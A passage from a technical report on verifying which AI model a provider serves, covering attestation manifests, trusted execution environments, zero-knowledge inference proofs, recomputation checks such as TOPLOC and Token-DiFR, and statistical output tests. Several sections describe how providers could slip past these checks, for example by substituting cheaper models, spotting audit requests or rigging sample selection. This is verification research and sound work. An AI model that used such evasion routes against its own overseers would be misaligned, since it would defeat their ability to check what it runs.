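The provider could combine the manifest's entries in a Merkle tree and attach the root to each answer. It could then show an auditor one entry, such as the system prompt, and prove that the entry belongs to the manifest without revealing the others.

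Publishing a hash does not reveal a long, confidential prompt, but short entries can be guessed. For example, OpenAI's interface accepts seven levels of reasoning effort, so anyone could hash all seven and see which one matches. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it and giving the number only to auditors.

The harder problem is that the manifest would change often. Suppose a provider runs a model on three kinds of chip while gradually introducing a new software version, a new filter and a new prompt. If old and new versions can occur in any combination, 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 configurations are in use at once, all under one model name. If the provider also updates something every day, a ten-day evaluation covers at least ten successive sets of manifests.

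Evaluators could ask for a frozen copy of the service to get a single manifest to report, but after a few days hardly any users would get exactly that configuration. Because configurations change so often, a rule that every answer must come from an evaluated manifest would be unworkable. It could also be dangerous, because urgent fixes would have to wait for a new evaluation. For example, the rule would have delayed OpenAI's emergency edit to the system prompt of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

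A more practical rule for an evaluation report could require the weights, filters and system prompt to match exactly, accept any driver version from an approved list, and ignore which data centre handled the request. vLLM already offers a small choice of this kind by letting operators leave the division among chips out of its code. The parties would have to agree on the list before the evaluation, or the provider could later describe any change as minor.

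The provider could then enter each new manifest in a public log with the date and the parts that changed. If a filter changed, outside testers could repeat only the tests that depend on it. Some providers would object that competitors could use the log to see when products are updated, and attackers could use it to see when a filter is new. Delaying the entries about filters would help with the second objection, but users would also learn about those changes later.

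## Hardware attestation of the model in use

A manifest helps outsiders only if the provider's servers run what it lists. Remote attestation gives outsiders evidence of this from the servers' hardware. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. In current AI services, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), often with one or more GPUs attached.

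### How remote attestation works

The AI company Cohere offers a hosted service called Model Vault Encrypted, still in beta, that attests its servers to customers. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* sets out the process, which has five parts:

1. The machine measures its software as it starts. The processor hashes the firmware, the operating system and the serving software, and engineers call these hashes measurements.
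2. The chip signs a report of the measurements with a secret key that only genuine chips from that manufacturer hold.
3. The report answers a fresh challenge. The customer's software sends a random number, the nonce, and the signed report must contain it. A provider therefore can't replay an old report from a machine that has since changed.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values that Cohere has published for its approved software.
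5. The machine creates an encryption key pair inside the TEE, and the report covers the public key. The customer's software encrypts its request with that key, so only the attested machine can read it.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the report as a signature over a hash of the code and the nonce. With the encryption key added, it becomes

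σ = Sign(sk, m ‖ n ‖ H(pk)),

where sk is the chip's secret signing key, m the measurements, n the nonce and pk the public encryption key. If the provider loads different software, m no longer matches the published value. If it replays an old report, n is wrong. If it puts an ordinary machine in front of the attested one, that machine receives requests it can't decrypt.

Each layer of software can check the next, so the chip does not have to read all of it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes such a chain for the servers that summarise users' messages. The processor measures the firmware, the core of the operating system and a small start-up file system. That file system contains the expected hash of the main file system, which contains the program that checks the serving software. A GPU needs its own report, which the virtual machine compares with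 NVIDIA's reference values before it finishes starting.

Cohere's customers check the evidence in one of two ways, depending on the processor. On AMD processors, the customer's software sends the nonce and examines the processor's report directly. On Intel processors, an Intel service does this and issues a signed token that expires within minutes. The second method is simpler for the customer, but it relies on Intel to check reports from its own chips.

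Attestation establishes which software ran, but not how good it is. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) makes this point about a funding agency that scores proposals with a language model. An applicant could confirm that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on the original proposal, but the score could still be unfair.

### Attestable Audits

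The process described so far identifies the software on a server, but to tie a user's answer to an evaluation, someone must also attest the evaluation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do both when the developer won't hand over the weights and the auditor won't reveal the test questions. Each side checks a TEE's report, then encrypts its files and sends them to the TEE. Both sides can inspect the program inside to see what it will do with the files.

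The protocol begins with an optional preparation stage. The developer sends a full model, M, to a TEE, which quantises it into a smaller model, M_q. The TEE hashes both models and publishes an attestation that M_q came from M.

For the audit, the developer sends the model to a new TEE, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code in either side's files from tampering with the rest of the machine. It then publishes a single overall result, R, with an attestation that ties R to the hashes of the model and the test. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them.

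At the inference stage, a third TEE downloads these attestations and includes them in its own report to users. The developer loads the model, and the TEE shuts down if the model's hash is not one that the attestations cover. A user sends an encrypted prompt, p, and gets back an answer, x, with a fresh attestation over

H(M), p, x and R.

The user can keep this record as evidence that a model with a known hash and audit result gave that answer to that prompt. If the answer is dangerous, the user can use the record to show a regulator what the audit missed. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, the claim is bound for each answer separately, even if the provider serves another model an hour later.

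According to the paper's text, the audit attestation covers the result R, but in the pseudocode the TEE signs only the hashes of the model and the test, and R is published separately. Someone could then publish a better result alongside a genuine attestation. In any real version, the TEE should sign both hashes and R together.

### The cost of the prototype

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that at the time ran only on CPUs. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, at 4 bits per weight on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests. For comparison, they also ran the same 4-bit model outside the enclave and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

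| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge, correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 / 0.12).

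The paper's abstract and conclusion give a much lower figure, 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference. That ratio is $2.61 divided by $0.12, which compares an ordinary processor with the GPU and leaves out the enclave. The paper separately reports that the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, and multiplying the two ratios gives 48 again.

Most of the extra cost therefore came from running the model without a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it doubled the hourly price because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a larger machine, part of which the enclave could not use.

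### Auditing one model and serving another

The preparation stage made the prototype possible because a 4-bit model needs much less memory. But the protocol also lets a developer audit the 4-bit model, M_q, and then serve the full model, M. Schnabl and colleagues describe the audit of M_q as a valid approximation for M. However, the attestation, like Sharif's conversion record, proves only that one model came from the other, not that they behave alike.

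This reopens the gap between sample and product inside a system meant to close it. The gap is easy to overlook because the final attestation shows R next to the hash of M, although R came from testing M_q. A user would have to look up the earlier attestations to find out which model was tested.

In the prototype's results, the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 7.5 points lower on general knowledge than the 16-bit model on the GPU. Quantisation may explain only part of this gap, since the GPU version could also read longer inputs. Leaving out answers that the scoring program couldn't parse raises the enclave model's score to 57.4%, so much of the loss may have been due to formatting. The same 4-bit model's score also varied by four points across the three CPU set-ups, because the software picks tokens partly at random.

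The toxicity results look more reassuring, with 12 toxic answers out of 500 from the enclave and 13 from the GPU. But with counts this low, chance alone could move either rate by more than a percentage point.

When Schnabl and colleagues wrote, auditing a large model at full precision was difficult because a TEE could not yet span several GPUs. They expected a version on suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but later measurements suggest a much smaller overhead.

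### The overhead on GPUs

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the TEE to the GPU and encrypts data moving between the GPU and the processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested this mode on a machine with eight B200 GPUs, running each workload with and without protection. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, where the GPUs exchange more encrypted data.

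Poor settings cause much larger losses. On a single GPU, a standard version of the serving program SGLang lost 35% to 39% of its performance, but less than 1% after Asad and Grunseid changed its settings and applied patches. The loss comes mainly from the many small commands that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 16 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.5. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when the GPU received all the commands as one recorded batch.

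Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and tuned their set-up carefully. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on an older GPU rented from Google Cloud. Throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second (15.0%) for Mistral-7B, a small model, and from 994 to 820 (17.5%) for the larger Qwen3-30B. The paper gives these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, confidential figure.

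Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. Wang and colleagues at Mozilla advise planning for 15% to 25% more capacity. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on the H200, another NVIDIA GPU, the penalty was high for short inputs and small batches and fell as both grew.

Even a 20% loss would raise a price of $0.12 per 100,000 tokens to only $0.15, compared with $5.80 in the Nitro prototype. These studies don't give the full cost of a secure service, because Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or start-up, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, one of the start-up protections, switched off. But the penalty now looks too small to justify auditing a 4-bit copy of a model that the provider serves at 16 bits.

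### Checking weights as they load

The chip measures software at start-up, but a server running a large model usually reads the weights from disk later. A basic report would therefore look the same whichever weights the server loaded.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in TEEs, published a solution called Modelwrap in February. It works in three steps:

1. Modelwrap downloads a fixed version of a model and packs it into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into blocks of 4 kilobytes and computes a Merkle root over them.
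2. Tinfoil puts the root in the start-up instructions for the operating system. The chip measures these instructions, so the signed report covers the root before the server has read any weights.
3. Whenever the server reads a block, a standard Linux component called dm-verity hashes it and checks it against the root. If the block doesn't match, the server gets an error instead of the data.

The attestation report therefore commits the machine to weights it has not loaded yet. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks. Each block of the tree holds 128 hashes, so dm-verity needs four levels to get from any block to the root. The tree adds about 0.8% to the image size.

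Checking every read protects against an operator who supplies the right file for a signature check and then changes the disk. The checks make the first load from a fast disk about 80% slower, but the model runs at full speed once the weights are in the GPU's memory.

For a public model, anyone can download the same version, run Modelwrap and compare the root with the one in the report. If the roots match, the customer knows that the server can read only the published weights. The server program could still round those weights in memory to save money, so the report also has to cover the program and its launch settings.

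### What production services attest in 2026

Most services with attestation use it mainly to keep users' data private, and proving which model answered is secondary. To protect a private message, a company must show that its software can't copy the message elsewhere. Weights alone can't copy it, so a privacy system doesn't need to measure them.

| Service | What users' software checks | Does it cover the weights? |
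|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Server software and weight root | Yes, and anyone can recompute the root for public models |
| Meta, for WhatsApp | Server software and logged digests | Yes, but the weights are secret |
| Cohere (beta) | Processor, GPU and server software | Yes, according to Cohere, but with no separate weight hash |
| Google Private AI Compute | Front-end server only | Google's white paper mentions only program files |
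| Apple Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Software that Apple has approved | Apple's announcement mentions only program files |

Meta comes closest to a manifest for the whole service. It logs a hash of the server software, the model, the system prompts, the thresholds for its integrity checks and the list of trending topics. The TEE checks the models and prompts against their log entries before loading them. The internet company Cloudflare keeps the log and signs each entry with a date.

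If Meta replaced the model, it would have to add a new entry to the log, and outsiders can ask Cloudflare when new entries arrived. They would learn that something had changed but not what, because Meta keeps its models and system prompts private. Meta also describes the log as simple, with no Merkle tree, so outsiders depend on Cloudflare to keep it honestly.

Cohere is less clear about weights. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that any change to the software image, model or configuration changes the measurements. But the long list of measured items in its *Verifying Your Deployment* has no separate entry for the weights. A customer could detect a change from the approved set-up, but might not be able to tell whether the model or other software had changed.

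Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that runs Gemini models for phone features. The phone checks a front-end server, which then connects to the machines that run the model. Google allows those machines into the system after comparing their measurements with its own internal values. The phone has to rely on the front end to verify the machines, and as Google describes the system, nothing the phone checks would reveal a change in the model's weights.

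Google hired the security firm NCC Group (2025) to review the design, including the attestation between the front end and the model servers. The review covers the system only as it was at the time. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, but *OpenPcc* (2026) describes the system's assurances as "difficult to verify".

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all program files for inspection and to keep a permanent ledger of the hardware. Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that the software on the host machines is open source. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

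### Trust in the chip and its maker

Every signature in this process comes from a key that a chip maker controls or certifies. Duddu and He explicitly assume that the parties accept any report that carries the manufacturer's signature. If a manufacturer signed false reports or lost control of its keys, an ordinary machine could be made to look like a TEE.

The operator's access to the hardware matters more for detecting model substitution than for protecting privacy. A company that promises privacy is mostly guarding against hackers and rogue employees. With substitution, the provider itself may be the one swapping the model, and it often has the machine in its own building. A Bordeaux inspector who seals a tank in the grower's cellar has the same problem, since the seal works only if the grower can't open it unnoticed. Cohere's *Security Model* lists attacks that need deep physical access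 among the remaining risks.

Researchers have found flaws that break the protections of some TEEs. Chip makers can fix many of these flaws with new firmware, and the signed report shows which version a machine has. WhatsApp, for example, rejects machines with firmware below a minimum version. This check protects users from a flaw only after a fix has been published.

Using hardware from more than one manufacturer reduces dependence on any one of them. For parts that could leak users' data, Apple requires evidence rooted in at least two independent vendors. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several kinds of TEE, so that each reader can choose which to trust. But this puts the weights and test questions in several TEEs, and a flaw in any one could expose them.

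The signatures also depend on cryptography. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect attestation signatures, including the ECDSA signatures that AMD's chips use.

### Parts outside the measurement

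A report covers only what the system measured. When a WhatsApp user asks about recent news, the model can write a search query and send it out of the TEE to a search company. The results shape the answer, but the system doesn't measure them. The same is true of any outside tool or live document.

Attestation also can't detect a fault in approved software. Anthropic's servers dropped likely tokens in 2025 because of a compiler bug, and an accurate attestation report would still have shown the expected compiler. An attacker who exploits a flaw after start-up may also leave the start-up measurements unchanged.

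Cohere publishes its own code so that customers can rebuild it and compare the measurements, but some low-level firmware from the chip maker and cloud company is closed source. Customers can only confirm that this firmware is a known version.

### Secret weights

Outsiders can't recompute the hash of a closed model. Tinfoil points out that users can still verify that they get the same model every time, but they can't tell from the hash what the model is or whether anyone has evaluated it.

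The developer can keep the weights secret from the hosting company as well. Under the design in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the weights become readable only inside a measured, approved workload. This protects the developer from theft but does not help a user who doubts the developer.

An evaluation report could supply the missing information without revealing the weights to the evaluator or the user. The evaluator would test the model inside a TEE and publish the attested hash with the results. A user whose server reports the same hash would then know that the results apply. Meta already logs the digest of its WhatsApp model, so it would mainly need an evaluator to publish attested test results for that digest.

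### Requests sent to other machines

The encryption in the last step of attestation hides the text of a request from Cohere's load balancer, the software that distributes requests among servers. The load balancer can still see the model's name and the size of the request. If it sends the request to an unattested machine, that machine can't decrypt it.

A request can still reach the wrong attested machine if the user's software accepts any server on an approved list and the list includes servers for both a large model and a cheaper one. To prevent this, the software must require a particular weight hash or check the hash that comes with each answer, as in Attestable Audits.

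Attestation doesn't protect users whose software skips the check. Cohere warns that the green shield in its app is only a status display, and that customers should rely on their own software's check. Many people who use AI through a website or an ordinary API don't check. A provider could keep attested machines for the customers who do and serve everyone else from cheaper ones, much as a bottler could save its best wine for the four bottles it keeps for inspectors.

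## Proving or recomputing individual answers

Hardware attestation depends on the chip maker's keys and on a machine that is often in the provider's building. Two other methods of checking an answer don't require trust in the machine that produced it. The provider can prove mathematically that the answer came from particular weights, or someone who holds the weights can rerun the model on the same input.

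### Proofs that tie an evaluation to an answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs to connect a model's test results with its later answers. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. Their scheme has four steps:

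1. The provider turns the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic conditions that every correct run satisfies. It commits to its weights W through their hash, H(W).
2. The provider runs the model on the test questions. For each question x it publishes the answer f(x), the hash H(W) and a proof that weights with this hash give this answer.
3. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score. If the provider wants to keep the answers private, it can publish a further proof that covers only the total.
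4. Later, a user who asks a new question x* receives f(x*), a new proof and a hash. If the proof is valid and the hash matches the one in the evaluation, the evaluated weights can produce that answer.

The user never sees the weights, although the proofs reveal the general type of model. The provider can answer immediately and deliver the proof later, or prove only the answers that users challenge. South and colleagues suggest using random challenges to get a probabilistic guarantee with little computation.

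In 2024, the obstacle was the time and storage needed to produce a proof. The largest language model in their tests was a version of nanoGPT with 250,000 parameters. Proving a single token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and the prover needed a 219-gigabyte key. The resulting proof was only 0.7 megabytes and took under three seconds to verify.

Checking is so much cheaper than proving because the checker doesn't repeat the computation. The prover expresses the numbers from the run as polynomials, and a correct run makes certain polynomials equal. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the checker compares them at a random point among N possible ones, a false claim therefore passes with a probability of at most

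d / N.

With a polynomial of degree one million and 2¹²⁴ possible points, the chance that false numbers match the true ones at a random point is about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. The prover has to commit to its numbers before it learns the point, or it could choose false numbers that match there.

### The largest models so far

The survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) credits zkLLM with the first proofs for a language model of 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that zkLLM needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, plus a one-time 986 seconds to commit to the weights. Misreadings of these figures have made some later estimates far too pessimistic. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats the 986 seconds as the time per token and concludes that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days.

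The largest model with a published proof is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic produced the proof with FlashProve, a system it presented in November 2026. Solberg's system, Sable, appeared the same month and proves smaller models but longer texts.

| System | Model | Tokens in the run | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
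|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13B | 2,048 | 803 s | 183 kB for the 7B model | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7B | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | About 18.8 MB per request | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | No |

The size of the zkLLM proof comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). All the times are for a single GPU, but the GPUs differ, so the times are only roughly comparable.

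FlashProve and Sable also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the most probable next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as a valid shorter reply. Sable covers every generated token, the stopping rule and the random choices. But each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. That rules Sable out for closed models, at least until Solberg adds a zero-knowledge layer.

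A multiple-choice test requires checking only one token per question if the model answers with a single letter. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 such questions would take about 2.6 hours on one GPU, provided each fits in 1,024 tokens. At the speed of the 2024 experiment, 1,000 tokens from nanoGPT, a model less than a millionth of Maverick's size, would have taken 32 days. The evaluation that South and colleagues described is now practical for simple tests. Many current models reason for thousands of tokens before answering, and a one-token test would not check that reasoning.

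Proving every answer is still expensive. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model, and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A service with a million such requests a day would pay $64,000 a day. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an efficient server needs to read the same text.

### Proving a copy of the model

Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas commercial services normally use floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds at every step. The most probable token differs between FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5, the figure is 13.7%.

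A provider that serves the floating-point model could therefore fail to prove an honest answer. If the versions disagreed independently at 7% of positions, a 20-token answer would match in full only about 23% of the time (0.93²⁰). The provider can avoid this by serving the integer version, but evaluators would then have to test that version too. Solberg built a server that runs the integer version. With 32 simultaneous requests, it generated text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version.

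Song instead proves randomly chosen parts of the floating-point run, with an allowance for rounding. The provider can keep its ordinary server unchanged, but the guarantee is weaker. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song's complete tests used models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the mathematical argument that the newest version hides the weights was unfinished. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves randomly selected layers of a model, and reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

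### Why the same weights give different answers

Much of the complexity of these methods comes from keeping the weights secret. *zkComposer* (2026) points out that users who had the weights could rerun the model and check the response. But the second answer may differ from the first even when nobody has cheated.

The main reason is that rounding makes the result depend on the order of additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU rounds much more finely but adds billions of numbers per token.

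The order depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the server is processing. In some models, other users' requests can also affect which "experts", or specialised parts of the network, process a token. A tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although it always picked the most probable token. Most services deliberately add randomness, so a checker also needs the seed, the number from which the server generated its random choices.

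Engineers can remove the variation by writing GPU programs that add numbers in the same order however busy the server is. If the provider and the checker then use the same chip and software, their results should match exactly. Whole-number arithmetic makes a fixed order unnecessary, because sums of whole numbers are the same in any order. Both methods require providers to change how they serve the model, and many services run on several types of chip.

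### Checking within a tolerance

The checker can instead accept small differences. It feeds the recorded question and answer into the model together and examines what the model would have produced at each position, so an early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. This also takes less GPU time than generating the answer again, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a known text at once.

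TOPLOC, the method of Ong and colleagues, compares the model's internal values. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The checker recomputes the values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its scale. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, and it also sets limits on smaller differences.

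When Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC with different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatches, while runs with an altered prompt had at least 67 and runs with a different model at least 125. TOPLOC had no false positives or false negatives, and a check took 81 milliseconds. The team set the limits after looking at some of the same data, which usually makes a test look more accurate than it is, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide enough that the exact limit hardly matters for these cases. The margin was small when they compared 8-bit with 16-bit models, and they expect slight retraining or minor prompt changes to be harder to detect.

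A provider could also generate the answer with a cheaper model and use the advertised one only to compute the fingerprints. Genuine fingerprints show that the advertised model processed the text, but they can't show that it generated the text.

Token-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. A common way of choosing is to give every possible token a score, add a random number from the seed and take the highest total. The checker repeats this with the same seed and measures how far the provider's token falls short:

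gap = (ℓᵥ + T·gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T·gₚ),

where v is the checker's token and p the provider's, ℓ is a token's score, g its random number and T the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness. Suppose the checker's best token is "blue", with a total of 5.5. If the provider's answer has "grey", with 5.4, rounding could explain the gap of 0.1. If it has "seven", with 2.1, the gap is 3.4 and rounding is a poor explanation.

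More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit version from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, took more text to detect, in that case 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The provider's only extra work is using a known seed, and the checker processes each answer once.

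The tolerance has to be wide enough for every set-up the parties accept. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that a popular open-source program differed from their reference program about as much as the 8-bit memory setting did. They left the program out of their main definition of honest variation, and acknowledge that users may define it differently. When the honest group included different GPU types, the standard score also failed to detect a small change in that model's temperature.

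### How many answers to check

Suppose a provider uses another model for 1% of its answers, and a checker who never makes mistakes examines 300 answers chosen at random. Each has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance of catching at least one substitute is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%.

The next table gives the number of checks for other rates of substitution.

| Share of answers from another model | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one | Checks for a 99% chance |
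|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the service, as long as it handles far more answers than the checker examines. Random checks are therefore very efficient at detecting widespread substitution but poor at detecting rare changes. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, 300 random checks would have had only about a 9% chance of including an affected answer.

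The calculation depends on the provider recording its answers before it knows which ones the checker will select. Otherwise it could answer with a cheaper model and run the proper one only for the selected questions. The provider could publish a Merkle root of each day's records, and someone else could then draw the sample. An estate in Côtes de Bourg similarly has to declare a bottling before it learns whether Quali-Bordeaux will test it. The records need to include the system prompt, the settings and the seed, or the checker can't repeat the run. Users could ask the provider to show that their own answers are in the records, which would make it risky to leave out bad answers.

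The provider must also not control which samples are checked. In Song's main design, the provider's own software selects them by hashing its records, so a dishonest provider could keep altering the records slightly until it got a favourable selection. To allow for up to 2⁶⁴ attempts, Song needs 315 samples per answer, even to catch only a provider that falsifies half of the work. If the random seed comes from outside, 153 samples are enough, though at a less strict error rate.

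The sample must also come from real user traffic. Anyone can already test a company that hosts an open model by sending it questions at temperature zero, which requires no seed, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest host could recognise such requests and use the proper model only for them. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a better arrangement for training a model with the help of untrusted computers. Validators used TOPLOC to check random samples of the actual work, and the contributors did not know which parts the validators would check.

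Real checks also make mistakes. If a check catches only half of the substitutes, the 95% falls to 78%. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer, 300 checks would produce an average of three alarms for an honest provider and about six for the provider that substitutes 1% of its answers. One alarm wouldn't prove substitution, so the checker would need a much lower false-alarm rate or a second, more sensitive test of each flagged answer. Pooling the answers wouldn't help much, because the 99% that are genuine would hide the rest.

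### Secrecy, cost and trust

| | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the weights | Only the provider | The checker as well |
| Cost per checked answer | Tens of times the cost of running the model | Usually less than generating the answer |
| What the result applies to | So far, mostly an integer version of the model | The served model, within a tolerance |
| Whom users must trust | The cryptography and the proving software | The checker, unless the weights are public |

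Recomputation is the better choice for an open model because anyone can do it, and checkers who disagree can compare their results. Checking 300 answers of 500 tokens each would cost less than a dollar at typical prices of a few dollars per million tokens.

The provider of a closed model would have to give an outside checker its most valuable asset, along with the private conversations of the users whose answers the checker selects. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposes limiting this risk by rerunning the work inside a monitored facility that confidential data never leaves. The parties wouldn't need to agree on a chip they all trust, but they would need guards, access controls and inspections of the wiring. Users would still have to trust the result the checker reports.

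A proof removes the need for such a checker, but users still depend on the proving software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to verify FlashProve's protocol, but they only tested the code that implements it. Users also need an evaluation tied to the same commitment, and the proof has to cover any secret system prompt, as Song's does.

A provider could combine the two methods by proving only a random sample of its recorded answers. No outsider would see the weights. At FlashProve's speed, 300 proofs would take one GPU about 46 minutes. For now, each proof would cover a single token by default, and the provider would have to serve customers the integer version of the model.

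## Testing a served model by its outputs

Recomputation from the provider's records, attestation, and proofs all need the provider's cooperation. Without it, a customer or researcher can still send the model questions and study the answers. This evidence is weaker, but anyone with an account can collect it.

### The question as a statistical test

Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce many different answers. Statisticians call the possible answers, together with their probabilities, a distribution. Let P be the distribution of the advertised model and Q that of the served one. An auditor can't observe Q directly and has to work from samples. The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the provider is honest and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong:

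H₀: P = Q for every question in the test.

The false-alarm rate is the chance that the test flags an honest provider, and power is the chance that it flags a real substitution. Judging a test takes both figures, since a test that never flags anyone has a false-alarm rate of zero but no power. Auditors usually fix the false-alarm rate, often at 5%, and then look for the most powerful test they can run.

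A test's power also depends on what the provider returns. Every service returns text, and some also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek offered up to 20 log-probabilities per token and Anthropic offered none.

### Comparing two sets of answers

An early test, from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. "The sky is blue today" and "The sky is grey today" match at four positions out of five. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then computes

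distance = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q).

If the same model produced both sets, answers resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, and the distance is close to zero. To check whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute the distance each time.

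With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (services offering a particular model) from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. It flagged 11 of them, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers were less varied than the original's, which a change in sampling settings could explain. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The paper discloses the connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

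*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The auditor generates 100 more answers to each prompt with a local copy of the model, scores every answer by how unlikely its words were, and finds where the provider's answer ranks among the local ones. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so if the ranks cluster at one end over 100 prompts, the provider is probably serving something else.

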